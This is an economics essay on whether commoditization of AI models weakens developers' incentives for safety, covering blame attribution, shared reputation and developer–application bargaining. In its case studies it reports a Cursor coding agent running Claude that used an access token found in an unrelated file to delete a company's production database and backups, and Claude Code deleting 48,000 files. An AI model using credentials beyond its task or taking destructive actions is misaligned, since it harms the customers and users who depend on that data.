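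The data, described in the working-paper version (Keeley 1988), covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses, and investors treated them as less likely to default. The value of a bank's charter corresponds to (p − c_H)/r in the margin condition. That value protected an outsider, the deposit insurer, because the event that harmed the insurer also put the bank out of business.

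Economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that it can make them safer by lowering interest rates on loans. A bank with market power charges its borrowers more interest, and borrowers with higher payments choose riskier projects, so more of them default. This objection is specific to lending and has no obvious equivalent for AI models, where a lower price does not make customers behave more safely and might allow more misuse.

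### When competition improves safety

This argument assumes that buyers learn about quality only after they buy. If they could judge it beforehand, a developer would not need a premium to keep it from cutting quality. Klein and Leffler note that well-informed buyers in a competitive market get each level of quality for what it costs to produce. In the example, a customer who wanted the safer model could buy it for $6, and a developer that skipped the safety work would have to sell its model for $4. Competition would then encourage safety, because a developer that offered less safety than customers wanted to pay for would lose them to one that offered more. Reliable public safety tests could therefore partly replace a profit margin as an incentive, at least for the harms that customers care about.

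Market power can also weaken a seller's incentive to be careful. The margin condition assumes that every customer leaves after a scandal, but a monopolist's customers may have no alternative. Suppose α is 0.2 and a monopolist has a margin of $4, but only a tenth of its customers would leave. Its expected loss from neglect is then 80 cents per million tokens, less than the $2 it would save. A developer with a margin of $1 whose customers would all leave expects to lose $2, so it has a stronger reason to be careful despite its thinner margin.

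Concentration may still have advantages for safety. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected few developers to remain at the frontier because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. This worried them, but they also thought it might allow developers to "better internalize" the risks of accidents and malicious use, meaning to take more account of harm to others. They reasoned that competition might push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

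Klein and Leffler's model suggests another way this could happen. They note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. A developer with a tenth of the market would bear about a tenth of that loss, while a monopolist would bear all of it. A monopolist would also find it harder to escape blame, because buyers would have no other developer to suspect.

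Vipra and Korinek set several dangers against the possible benefit. A dominant developer could charge more, supply less, and gain influence over its regulators. If firms across the economy used the same model, a single flaw could cause failures in many places at once. In a revised draft, Vipra and Korinek (2024) also warn that a monopolist could gather resources faster, build more powerful models, and have less incentive to take precautions. They allow that a responsible monopolist might develop AI in a more controlled way. But nothing in the economics ensures that a responsible firm will win. The published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leading developers, so the benefits and dangers of monopoly both remain hypothetical.

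### Harm that customers do not punish

A profit margin gives a developer a reason to keep a safeguard only if dropping it would drive customers away. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 per million tokens and prevents $50 of harm to people who aren't customers. If the developer's customers don't mind that harm, it loses no revenue by dropping the safeguard. In the formula, α is then effectively zero, so no margin is large enough to give the developer a financial reason to protect outsiders, even if it can afford to.

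Sometimes customers prefer the harmful product. Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet pollution limits. The car's owner wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the sale. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

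Garages in New York could not compete freely on price, which may have pushed them to compete on leniency. The effect might therefore be smaller in a market where prices can fall. AI developers do compete on price, but some of them face a similar temptation. An application firm whose users complain about refusals may prefer a model that refuses less, even if some of those refusals protect people from fraud. A developer with a comfortable margin can accept losing a few such customers. One with a thin margin may find that harder, though this concerns what it can afford rather than what it has to lose.

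As with Keeley's banks, future profits can still protect outsiders when the event that harms them would also ruin the firm. A developer would have a strong reason to prevent a harm that would, for example, lead a government to shut the developer down or drive away every customer. But a firm can lose no more than it is worth. A developer worth $2 trillion with a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe would lose $20 billion on average, while the expected harm to everyone else would be $200 billion. It would reject any safeguard that cost more than $20 billion, even one that removed the whole risk.

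## Who is blamed when the model is hidden

The attribution probability in the margin condition, α, is the product of the chances of three steps. Neglect has to cause a failure that somebody notices, that person has to find out which model the product runs on, and they have to conclude that the model was at fault rather than the application firm's prompts, tools or further training. α is therefore small if any one of these steps is unlikely.

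The table uses invented figures for the travel chatbot, with the same $2 saving from neglect and 10% interest rate as before. The last row shows the margin that would keep the developer careful if its sales depended on that group's reaction.

| Step | Traveller, model hidden | Traveller, model named on screen | Travel agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect causes a failure that they notice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
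| They identify the model | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| They conclude that the model was at fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution probability (α) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Margin needed per million tokens | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.50 |

Showing travellers the model's name cuts the margin needed from $4.00 to 80 cents. The agency already knows which model it uses, because it chose the model and pays for it. A developer unknown to the public can therefore still be held accountable by its direct customers, as long as they notice failures and can tell the model's faults from their own.

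### Cursor and the Kimi clause

On 19 March 2026, the code editor company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, and presented it as its own. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) puts Composer 2's price at $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The launch post did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor users identified Kimi K2.5 that month.

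According to a post in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, users had reportedly found the model's name in an API address, which software uses to send requests to a model. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. By 21 March Cursor had confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi, and a co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

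The forum poster also asked why Cursor had not followed a clause in Kimi K2.5's licence. If a commercial product or service has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the firm behind it must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". The clause also covers derivative works, so a firm can't avoid it by training the model further. Moonshot presumably wanted the credit, but displaying the name would also show users which model was involved when something went wrong.

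Cursor probably earned enough for the clause to apply. The Decoder reports that it has around 50,000 enterprise customers, so an average of only $400 a month from each would bring in $20 million. But Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership", and that deal may have had its own terms. If the clause did apply, Sanger's promise to name the base in the next model's blog post would not satisfy it, because the name has to appear in the product itself.

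Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said it was proud that Kimi had provided "the foundation". The embarrassment does not seem to have hurt Cursor much. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion, and that the next version, Composer 2.5, used Kimi K2.5 again.

Nobody had accused Composer 2 of causing harm, so the episode is evidence about credit and only indirectly about blame. The Decoder suggests that Cursor kept quiet because naming Kimi would have conceded that it could not build a frontier model itself. When a product succeeds, the application firm may want to hide its supplier, while the supplier has good reason to come forward. After a failure, those motives would probably reverse. Cursor might blame the base model, while Moonshot could blame the training Cursor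 added. Outsiders could be unable to tell whose mistake it was even if they knew which model was involved.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot's licence for its newer Kimi K3 model goes beyond requiring credit. Firms that sell access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Such agreements could bring Moonshot some of the hosting profit that an open-weight developer normally gives up, and so give it more to lose from a scandal.

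### A teddy bear and a deleted database

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma would discuss sexual fetishes and tell testers where to find knives and pills. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold the bear, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

Reporters readily named a developer, but not always the right one. The headline of Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* mentions only OpenAI. Near the end of the article, Landymore explains that the tips about pills and knives came from tests with a model by the French developer Mistral, which owners could select instead of OpenAI's. Landymore also traces the bear's instructions for lighting matches to the Mistral tests, but the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an AI-generated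 entry in an incident database, attributes them to GPT-4o.

OpenAI held the toymaker responsible. It told reporters that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear, spent a week reviewing its safety measures, and put it back on sale. By then owners could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, among other models, and Landymore could not get either company to say whether OpenAI had formally lifted the suspension. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", while AFP, also citing the website, reported that the bear now used a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. A parent who wanted to avoid the model involved in the incident would have struggled to find out whether the bear still used it.

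Campaigners and politicians concentrated on the toy companies. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, publicised a letter in which 100 experts and organisations asked AI toymakers to be more open. A letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) named OpenAI's GPT models but urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against companies that used or marketed AI in toys deceptively. PIRG later criticised the developers as well. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) describes a PIRG report suggesting that leading AI companies do little to police how paying customers use their models, so toymakers can build toys on models intended only for adults.

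A coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself) caused the other well-documented failure, and this time the victim knew every supplier involved. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task when the agent ran into a login problem. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume, which took nine seconds to delete, held the company's live database and recent backups.

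In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, stressed that Claude was the most capable and expensive model available, yet described the disaster as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway had let a token created for managing web addresses delete a customer's data without asking for confirmation. Crane left the model's own responsibility for a later post. This post ends with five demands, none of which concerns how Anthropic trains its models. It describes messages to Railway's chief executive but no contact with Anthropic or response from it.

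The press was more willing to mention the model. Tom's Hardware put Claude first in its headline, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names both Claude and Cursor. People further down the chain had less information. On the Saturday, drivers came to collect cars and found that the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The rental firm, PocketOS and Cursor stood between those drivers and Anthropic.

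A developer may escape blame even when its own name is on the product. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The article's summary line reads "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees". FAFO is slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the natural result, so Reddit's users apparently blamed the person using the tool.

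News reports of these failures named the model. Failures in which nobody identified the model are missing from this sample, so these cases cannot show how often a developer goes unnoticed.

### Experiments on how people divide blame

Experiments avoid that problem by telling everyone the same story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read about an AI that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. In some versions the user orders the hacking, and in others the AI chooses it. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the harm and how much blame it deserved.

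One experiment added the AI's developer, which had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results to release the model sooner. Participants judged the developer a major cause of the theft, despite its distance from the event, and rated it similarly for both kinds of neglect. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI.

Another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an agentic tool that carried it out, much as Claude and Cursor divided the work at PocketOS. When the AI had chosen to hack, the average blame score was 79 for the tool and 70 for the language model. When the user had ordered the hacking, the scores were 50 and 48. People blamed the part closer to the harm somewhat more, but they also blamed the model behind it.

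This suggests that people are willing to blame a developer once they know what it did. But Carro and Lagnado told participants what each party did in the theft, so they never had to notice a failure or identify a model. The study also didn't name the companies that made the language model and the tool, and a familiar brand might change the result.

Mock jurors were less inclined to blame the technology. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), only 97 of 389 valid responses, about 25%, assigned any fault to the AI system. The share was 37% to 40% in two stories where the firm deploying the AI had contributed to the harm, and 10% to 16% in two where the firm had not. In a second phase, some of the blame first placed on the AI moved to the victim or the user.

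Research on whether algorithms shield brands from blame is mixed. *When Algorithms Fail* proposes that consumers react less harshly to a brand when an algorithm made the mistake than when a person did, because they see the algorithm as having less of a mind. Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, reviewed such work and found that an algorithm shields the brand in some settings, but in others people blame the firm associated with a chatbot when it fails. They consider the evidence on immediate reactions, such as blame and lost trust, stronger than the evidence on lasting reputation or sales. The weaker evidence on lasting effects is a serious gap for the reputation argument, which depends on customers leaving and staying away.

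None of these studies used a more direct design, which would show people the same failing chatbot with and without its supplier's name and record which products they stopped using.

### When developers share a reputation

If people cannot tell whose model failed, they may think worse of every developer. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that humans judge all AIs for the actions of one. When buyers cannot tell producers apart, the producers share what economists call a collective reputation.

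The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in a 1996 article, *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. People observe each member's past behaviour imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group's record. A bad record can then sustain itself, because newcomers are distrusted even when they behave honestly, which gives them less reason to do so. The group may remain distrusted long after the original culprits have gone.

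Jason Winfree and Jill McCluskey's 2005 article, *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treats a shared reputation as a common resource, like a fishery. An apple grower who sells poor fruit under a regional name keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the name. Each grower has less reason to protect the name as more growers share it. Winfree and McCluskey recommend minimum quality standards.

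The same reasoning applies to hidden models. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and neglect by any one of them leads to a scandal that costs the industry $100 million in profit on average. A safeguard that prevents the scandal costs $30 million. A developer that expected to bear the whole loss would pay for the safeguard. But if nobody can identify the culprit, each developer loses $20 million, so the one that skipped the safeguard comes out $10 million ahead. With N equal developers, each bears 1/N of the damage it causes, so the safeguard is worth buying only if it costs less than $100 million divided by N. At $30 million, each developer would buy it if there were three of them, but not if there were four.

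The shared damage can also push developers towards joint standards. If all five neglect safety, the industry loses $500 million, or $100 million each. If all five buy the safeguard, each spends $30 million, so an agreement to buy it would leave every developer $70 million better off. But any one of them could gain another $10 million by quietly dropping its safeguard while the others kept theirs, so the agreement needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

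That is easier in a small industry whose members can inspect one another. In 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to evaluate its members' plants. Each operator had reason to fear that an accident at another's plant would turn the public against them all. AI developers are harder to bring into one organisation because there are dozens of them and the number has been growing.

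Differences in size among the developers help a little, because one with 40% of the market would bear $40 million of the damage in the example and would buy the safeguard even if nobody else did. Fame may matter as much as size. The reports about Kumma attached OpenAI's name to answers from Mistral's model. If people tend to blame the best-known developer, that developer has a strong interest in what hidden models do, including its rivals' models, and a little-known developer bears even less of the damage than its market share would suggest. Misplaced blame is a poor incentive, however, because OpenAI cannot avoid it by making its own model safer.

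### Making the model visible again

A supplier can get out of a collective reputation through ingredient branding, which means advertising a component to the people who buy the finished product. From 1991 Intel paid part of the advertising costs of computer makers that showed its "Intel Inside" logo. Three years later, news spread that its Pentium chip occasionally made mistakes in division. The logo had brought Intel credit, but customers also knew from it whom to blame, and they took their complaints to Intel even though other companies had built the computers. Intel eventually offered everyone a free replacement and took a charge of $475 million.

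AI developers sometimes get this publicity for free. CommandBar, a software vendor, argued in a blog post that every "GPT-powered" product launch amounts to "OpenAI inside". But the developer has little control over a label that the application firm writes, as FoloToy's use of the GPT name shows.

Ingredient branding is also least likely when models are interchangeable, which is the case where it matters most to the commoditization argument. A developer can persuade an application firm to display its name if the name helps sell the product. But if travellers don't care which of six similar models answers their questions, the agency has no reason to give the name space on the screen, and the developer has little reason to pay for it.

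Compulsory disclosure would identify the model whether or not any firm wanted to advertise it. Kimi's licence requires disclosure by contract, but it exempts smaller products, and only Moonshot can enforce it. Moonshot might well prefer to keep its name off a product caught in a scandal. A useful label would also have to state the model's version and how much the application firm had changed it. Labels help very little when the harm falls on people who don't use the product. The recipient of a fraudulent email never sees the application that produced it, and the sender won't name the model.

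Application firms usually know whose model they are using, except when a reseller labels it falsely. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places where the developers do not offer them. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Of 24 model endpoints tested at three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the shadow services. A firm that built a health chatbot on one of these services could easily blame Google for another model's mistakes.

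Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests of which model an API serves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the basic test, in which an auditor assumes that the service runs the model it advertises, then checks whether its answers would be too unlikely if that were true. But honest providers also produce different answers from the same model, because they choose different settings and add their own background instructions.

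*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and uses a separate copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is, meaning how improbable that model would find its wording. Each reply gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for the overall randomness of the replies. Replies from a different model should still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the scores above 3 and compares the total with what an honest provider's settings produce.

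The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. Across 26 endpoints with no substitution, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a simulated provider secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Substitution is harder to detect when the other model is closely related. In one set-up that mixed in replies from the previous version of the same model, the test never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

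The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot run this test on closed models such as Claude. The auditor also needs a claim to check. Cursor's launch post did not name a base model, and further training changes a model's answers, so the test would have been little help in identifying the model Composer 2 was built on.

Even when people know which model a product uses, they may not know whether the model or the application caused a failure. The application firm is usually best placed to find out, because it has the records and knows what it added. It can rerun the failed request on the model without its own prompts and tools, then on a rival model. But a firm that traces a failure to its supplier has little reason to publish the result, since that would remind its own customers of what went wrong. It may complain to the developer or switch to another one, while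 other firms keep buying the same model without hearing about the fault.

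## How application firms and developers bargain over safety

Even a developer that the public never blames can charge application firms more for a safer model. Tsoy studies how much safety work a developer would do if that higher price were its only motive. The amount depends on what share of the firms' savings the developer can collect, which is not the same as its profit margin.

### The four stages

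*Fine-Tuning Games*, a paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, had already described a developer that sells one general technology to several specialists, each of which *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) allows to improve it for a particular field. Tsoy adds competition between the specialists and a cost for accidents. With travel agencies as the specialists, events run in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much data to gather for safety training. Call the amount n.
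2. Each of m agencies bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency gathers k units of its own data and trains the model further.
4. The agencies compete for travellers. Each decides how many bookings to handle, and prices adjust until the market clears.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses n knowing how the agencies will respond.

An agency's total safety is k + n^ρ, where k is the amount of its own safety data and n is the amount of the developer's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general-purpose data suits the agency's task. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of the developer's data add as much safety as five units of the agency's own, but the developer's data helps every agency. A model with no extra safety training counts as n = 1, so the developer pays only for what it adds beyond that.

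More safety lowers an agency's cost per booking, c:

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how fast that cost falls as data accumulates. The formula follows research on scaling laws, which finds that a model's errors shrink smoothly, by smaller and smaller amounts, as its training data grows.

An agency keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. If k_m is the level of total safety at which that happens, the agency adds

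k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

So each agency tops up the developer's work to k_m, or adds nothing if the developer has already got there.

Competition between agencies affects k_m in two ways. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes bookings from the others, so each agency invests in safety partly to win those bookings. With ten agencies, β equal to 1 and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that agencies choose twice as much safety as would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also leaves each agency with less profit to protect, and Tsoy finds that k_m falls as the number of agencies grows.

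### Why the developer stops short

Tsoy models the fees using Nash-in-Nash bargaining, a standard method in which each agency and the developer divide the gain from their own deal, taking all other deals as given. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014) show in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* that, under certain conditions, firms that take turns making offers agree on approximately these fees if little time passes between offers. The developer's share of the gain is its bargaining power, φ. If φ is 0.5 and better training saves an agency $1 million, the developer can raise that agency's fee by $500,000.

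The trouble is that the developer has already paid for the training when the bargaining starts. It bears the whole cost and collects only a share of the benefit, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the developer charges a flat subscription, and the agencies are still doing some safety work of their own, it chooses

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is what a unit of data costs the developer and λ is what it costs an agency. The investment grows with m because the same training raises the fee from every agency.

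Suppose there are ten agencies, ρ is 0.5, a unit of data costs anyone $1 million, and k_m is 6. At φ = 0.5 the developer chooses n = (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25, which gives each agency 2.5 units of safety. Each agency adds the remaining 3.5 units.

| | Weak developer (φ = 0.2) | Equal bargaining (φ = 0.5) | Cheapest division of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's level (n) | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Safety each agency gets from it (n^ρ) | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
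| Safety each agency adds (k) | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Total safety | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's cost | $0 | $5.25 million | $24 million |
| Ten agencies' cost | $50 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| Total cost | $50 million | $40.25 million | $34 million |

Travellers are equally safe in all three columns, but the columns differ in who does the work and how much of it is wasted. When the developer is weak, ten agencies each pay for training that the developer could have done once for all of them.

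Raising n from 6.25 to 25 would cost the developer $18.75 million and save the agencies $25 million. At φ = 0.5, the developer would collect only $12.5 million of that saving, so it stops at 6.25. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the extra training, but each bargains alone.

Charging by the token makes the shortfall worse because it raises the cost of every booking, so agencies handle fewer. If the agencies are again moderately similar, each dollar the developer collects costs an agency about $1.23 in profit, and the safety level the developer chooses falls from 6.25 to about 4.1. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from token fees, so this is probably the more realistic case for developers that sell access to their models.

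Bargaining power can also change total safety, but only if the developer supplies so much that the agencies add nothing. Suppose there are 40 agencies instead of ten, with k_m still at 6 and β at 1. At φ = 0.5, the developer now has enough customers to raise total safety to about 7.1 by itself. If φ falls to 0.2, the developer supplies only 4, the agencies add 2, and total safety drops back to 6.

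### What a rival developer changes

Without a rival developer, an agency that rejects the developer's terms has to manage without AI. A rival gives the agency a better fallback, which economists call an outside option. Tsoy concludes that rivals lower the developer's fees but don't change its safety investment.

To see why, suppose AI saves each agency $30 million before any safety costs. With total safety at 6 and β again set to 1, accidents cost the agency $6 million, and its own training costs $3.5 million. That leaves a gain of $20.5 million. The developer takes half, $10.25 million, on top of the cost of running the model.

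Now a rival offers a model with no extra safety training at the cost of running it. The agency would have to add five units of safety itself, so it would gain $19 million, less $4 million for switching, which makes the rival's offer worth $15 million. The agency's deal with its current developer is worth only $5.5 million more than that. The two now have only this difference to divide, and the fee falls to $2.75 million.

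Although the developer has lost almost three quarters of its income above running costs, its reward for safety work is the same as before. Raising n from 1 to 6.25 makes each agency $1.5 million better off, whether or not the rival exists. The developer gets half of that from each of ten agencies, or $7.5 million in total, which is more than the $5.25 million the work costs.

This seems to contradict the earlier argument that a developer needs a profit margin to have a reason to be careful, but the two arguments assume different things about what buyers can see. In Klein and Leffler's market, buyers discover poor quality only after paying, whereas Tsoy's agencies know n before they agree on a fee. If the agencies could not see n, the developer could skip the training, save $5.25 million and charge the same fee. Application firms can test a model before they sign up, but tests may miss rare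 failures, so real markets probably fall between these two cases.

Tsoy's result also depends on the developer staying in business. The economic model includes the cost of safety work and of running the AI model, but not the cost of training it. After paying for safety work, the developer in the example has $97.25 million left without the rival and $22.25 million with it. If training had cost $50 million, the developer could recover that money only without the rival, so it would not train the model if it expected to face the rival.

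Tsoy's extension to several developers needs some obstacle like the $4 million switching cost. Without one, developers would undercut each other until they earned nothing and left the market. Full commoditization would remove the obstacle, so the reassuring result applies to a market that is only partly commoditized.

Rivals may also divide up the customers. Tsoy's argument changes the agencies' alternatives but holds fixed the number of agencies each developer serves, which is also in the formula. If two developers serve five agencies each, both choose n = (5 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or about 1.6, and the total cost of the same safety rises from $40.25 million to about $48.6 million. Market growth can offset this. If a developer's share halves while the market quadruples, it has twice as many customers to spread its safety work over.

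### When bargaining power falls

An application firm's outside option is what it would get by walking away from a deal with a developer. Bargaining power determines how the two sides divide the extra value the deal creates. A rival developer's price cut improves the firm's outside option. A developer that is short of cash and cannot afford a long negotiation has less bargaining power, even if no rival has changed its price.

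If competition also reduces φ, Tsoy's reassuring result no longer holds. At φ = 0.2, raising n from 1 to 6.25 would bring the developer $3 million in higher fees but cost $5.25 million, so the developer does no extra safety work.

*Buyer Power and Quality Improvements* (Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo, 2007) shows how buyers' bargaining power can reduce a producer's investment in quality. In its model, a single producer sells through two shops and chooses its quality before the shops make their offers. Each shop earns what it adds to the total profit. Suppose the producer and both shops can earn $100 together, and one shop alone would bring in $90. Each shop then gets $10 and the producer keeps $80. If the shops serve such different customers that one alone would bring in only $60, each gets $40 and the producer keeps $20. The producer invests less in quality when it expects to keep less,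 so stronger shops can end up earning less because they take a larger share of a smaller total.

By this reasoning, a developer has more bargaining power over a dozen similar travel chatbots, because it needs none of them in particular, than over a firm whose customers nobody else reaches. Commoditization among applications would therefore help developers. Battigalli and colleagues also find that shops have less power when the producer's costs rise steeply with output, because the shops then compete for that output. The shortage of computing power in 2026 may give developers a similar advantage, which would shrink as the shortage eased.

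Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about strong buyers. In their model, large buyers reduce the supplier's profit but increase its incentive to invest. They know of no formal argument that a buyer's size changes how the two sides split a gain, so they fix the split at half each and let size improve the buyer's outside option instead.

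This happens because an outside offer affects a deal only if the bargainer would really take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue this in *An Outside Option Experiment*, and their experiment supported the prediction. An agency whose current deal is worth $16 million gains nothing by mentioning an offer worth $15 million. But the agency in the example would get only $10.25 million without the rival's offer, so its threat to leave is believable. The developer has to leave it with $15 million and can keep everything above that. Every further dollar that safety work saves the agency now goes to the developer, which therefore chooses n = 25, the cheapest division of the work.

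Tsoy's own suggestion for markets with several developers supports the same conclusion. It uses a bargaining rule from *Equilibrium Provider Networks* (Ho and Lee, 2019), which studied how Californian health insurers negotiate with hospitals. Under this rule, a hospital receives either its ordinary Nash-in-Nash price or the price at which the insurer would be indifferent between keeping it and replacing it with an excluded hospital, whichever is lower. Ho and Lee's simulations suggest that an insurer free to exclude hospitals would pay about 12% less on average than one that had to include them all. If the replacement price is the lower one, however, a hospital that improves can charge for the full improvement. Applied literally to AI models, the rule implies that a rival's offer either has no effect on safety investment or raises it.

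The table compares these cases for the ten agencies. Fees are on top of running costs, and profit is before subtracting the cost of the original training run.

| Situation | Developer's level (n) | Fee per agency | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, φ = 0.5 | 6.25 | $10.25 million | $97.25 million |
| Rival's offer; the two sides split the difference, φ = 0.5 | 6.25 | $2.75 million | $22.25 million |
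| Rival's offer sets the fee | 25 | $8 million | $56 million |
| No rival, φ = 0.2 | 1 | $3.8 million | $38 million |
| Rival's offer; the two sides split the difference, φ = 0.2 | 1 | $0.8 million | $8 million |

Higher profit does not necessarily mean more investment in safety here. The developer earns more in the fourth row than in the second but does no more safety work.

The favourable third row assumes that the developer's safety work does nothing for its rival. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) shows what happens otherwise, using the example of a skipper and a chef who run a luxury cruise on the chef's yacht. By spending 11 on researching a better route, the skipper can raise the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. The chef could earn 50 without the skipper, so the chef is paid 50 and the skipper keeps the rest. The skipper's share therefore rises from 30 to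 50, which more than covers the cost of the research. If the skipper also improves the yacht's keel, the total cost rises to 16 and the chef could earn 60 alone. The skipper's share then rises only from 30 to 40, which is less than the work costs.

AI developers face the same problem when rivals can copy their safety methods. If a rival's model gained four fifths of the benefit of the developer's safety work, n for the developer in the third row would drop from 25 to 1. Publishing safety research may therefore benefit the public but weaken the developer's bargaining position.

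### Entry and open-weight models

A developer may face competition from a firm that has not yet entered the market. Tsoy supposes that such an entrant would serve an agency for a fee that covered its running costs and its safety training. An agency that wanted the entrant to match n = 6.25 would have to pay the full $5.25 million for training, a cost the existing developer spreads over ten customers. The existing developer can therefore bargain with each agency over only that $5.25 million. It gets half from each, or $26.25 million in total, and has $21 million left after paying for its own training.

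With subscription fees, the developer's profit is generally (mφ − 1)λ_p(n − 1). The threat of entry removes everything the developer earned from the usefulness of AI, leaving only the saving from shared safety work. If mφ is 1, as with two agencies and equal bargaining power, the developer earns nothing from that saving either. With ten agencies and φ at 0.2, the developer earns nothing because it does no extra safety work and so has nothing to share.

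Agencies can also use an open-weight model without paying a developer. Tsoy finds that if they only threaten to switch to it and stay with their developer, safety investment does not change. If they do switch, they lose the developer's extra training and must do that work themselves. In the example, each of the ten agencies adds five units and total safety stays at 6, but the cost rises from $40.25 million to $50 million.

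Tsoy writes that total safety is "generally lower" with open-weight models. By the paper's formulas, it falls only if the developer had been supplying more than k_m, as in the example with 40 agencies, where it would drop from about 7.1 to 6. Open weights could even raise total safety, because an agency that holds the weights can train the model however it likes. If that halved the agency's cost per unit of safety, k_m would rise from 6 to about 8.5. But the calculation assumes that the open model starts out as safe as the closed one. If it starts out less safe, the agencies would have to add more safety to reach the same level.

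### Safety work that application firms cannot do

Total safety stays at 6 in most of these cases because agencies can replace whatever the developer leaves out. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* calls this the "total effort" case, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on whoever does least. If safety worked that way, the weak developer's level of 1 would hold every agency's safety at 1, and the agencies would have no reason to add five units each.

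Giving travellers accurate advice about cancellations is close to a total-effort problem. An agency can train the model on its terms and conditions, restrict the chatbot to travel questions, check answers against its database and pass difficult cases to staff. Only the agency can do some of this work, because the developer does not know the agency's refund policy or control what the chatbot may change in the booking system.

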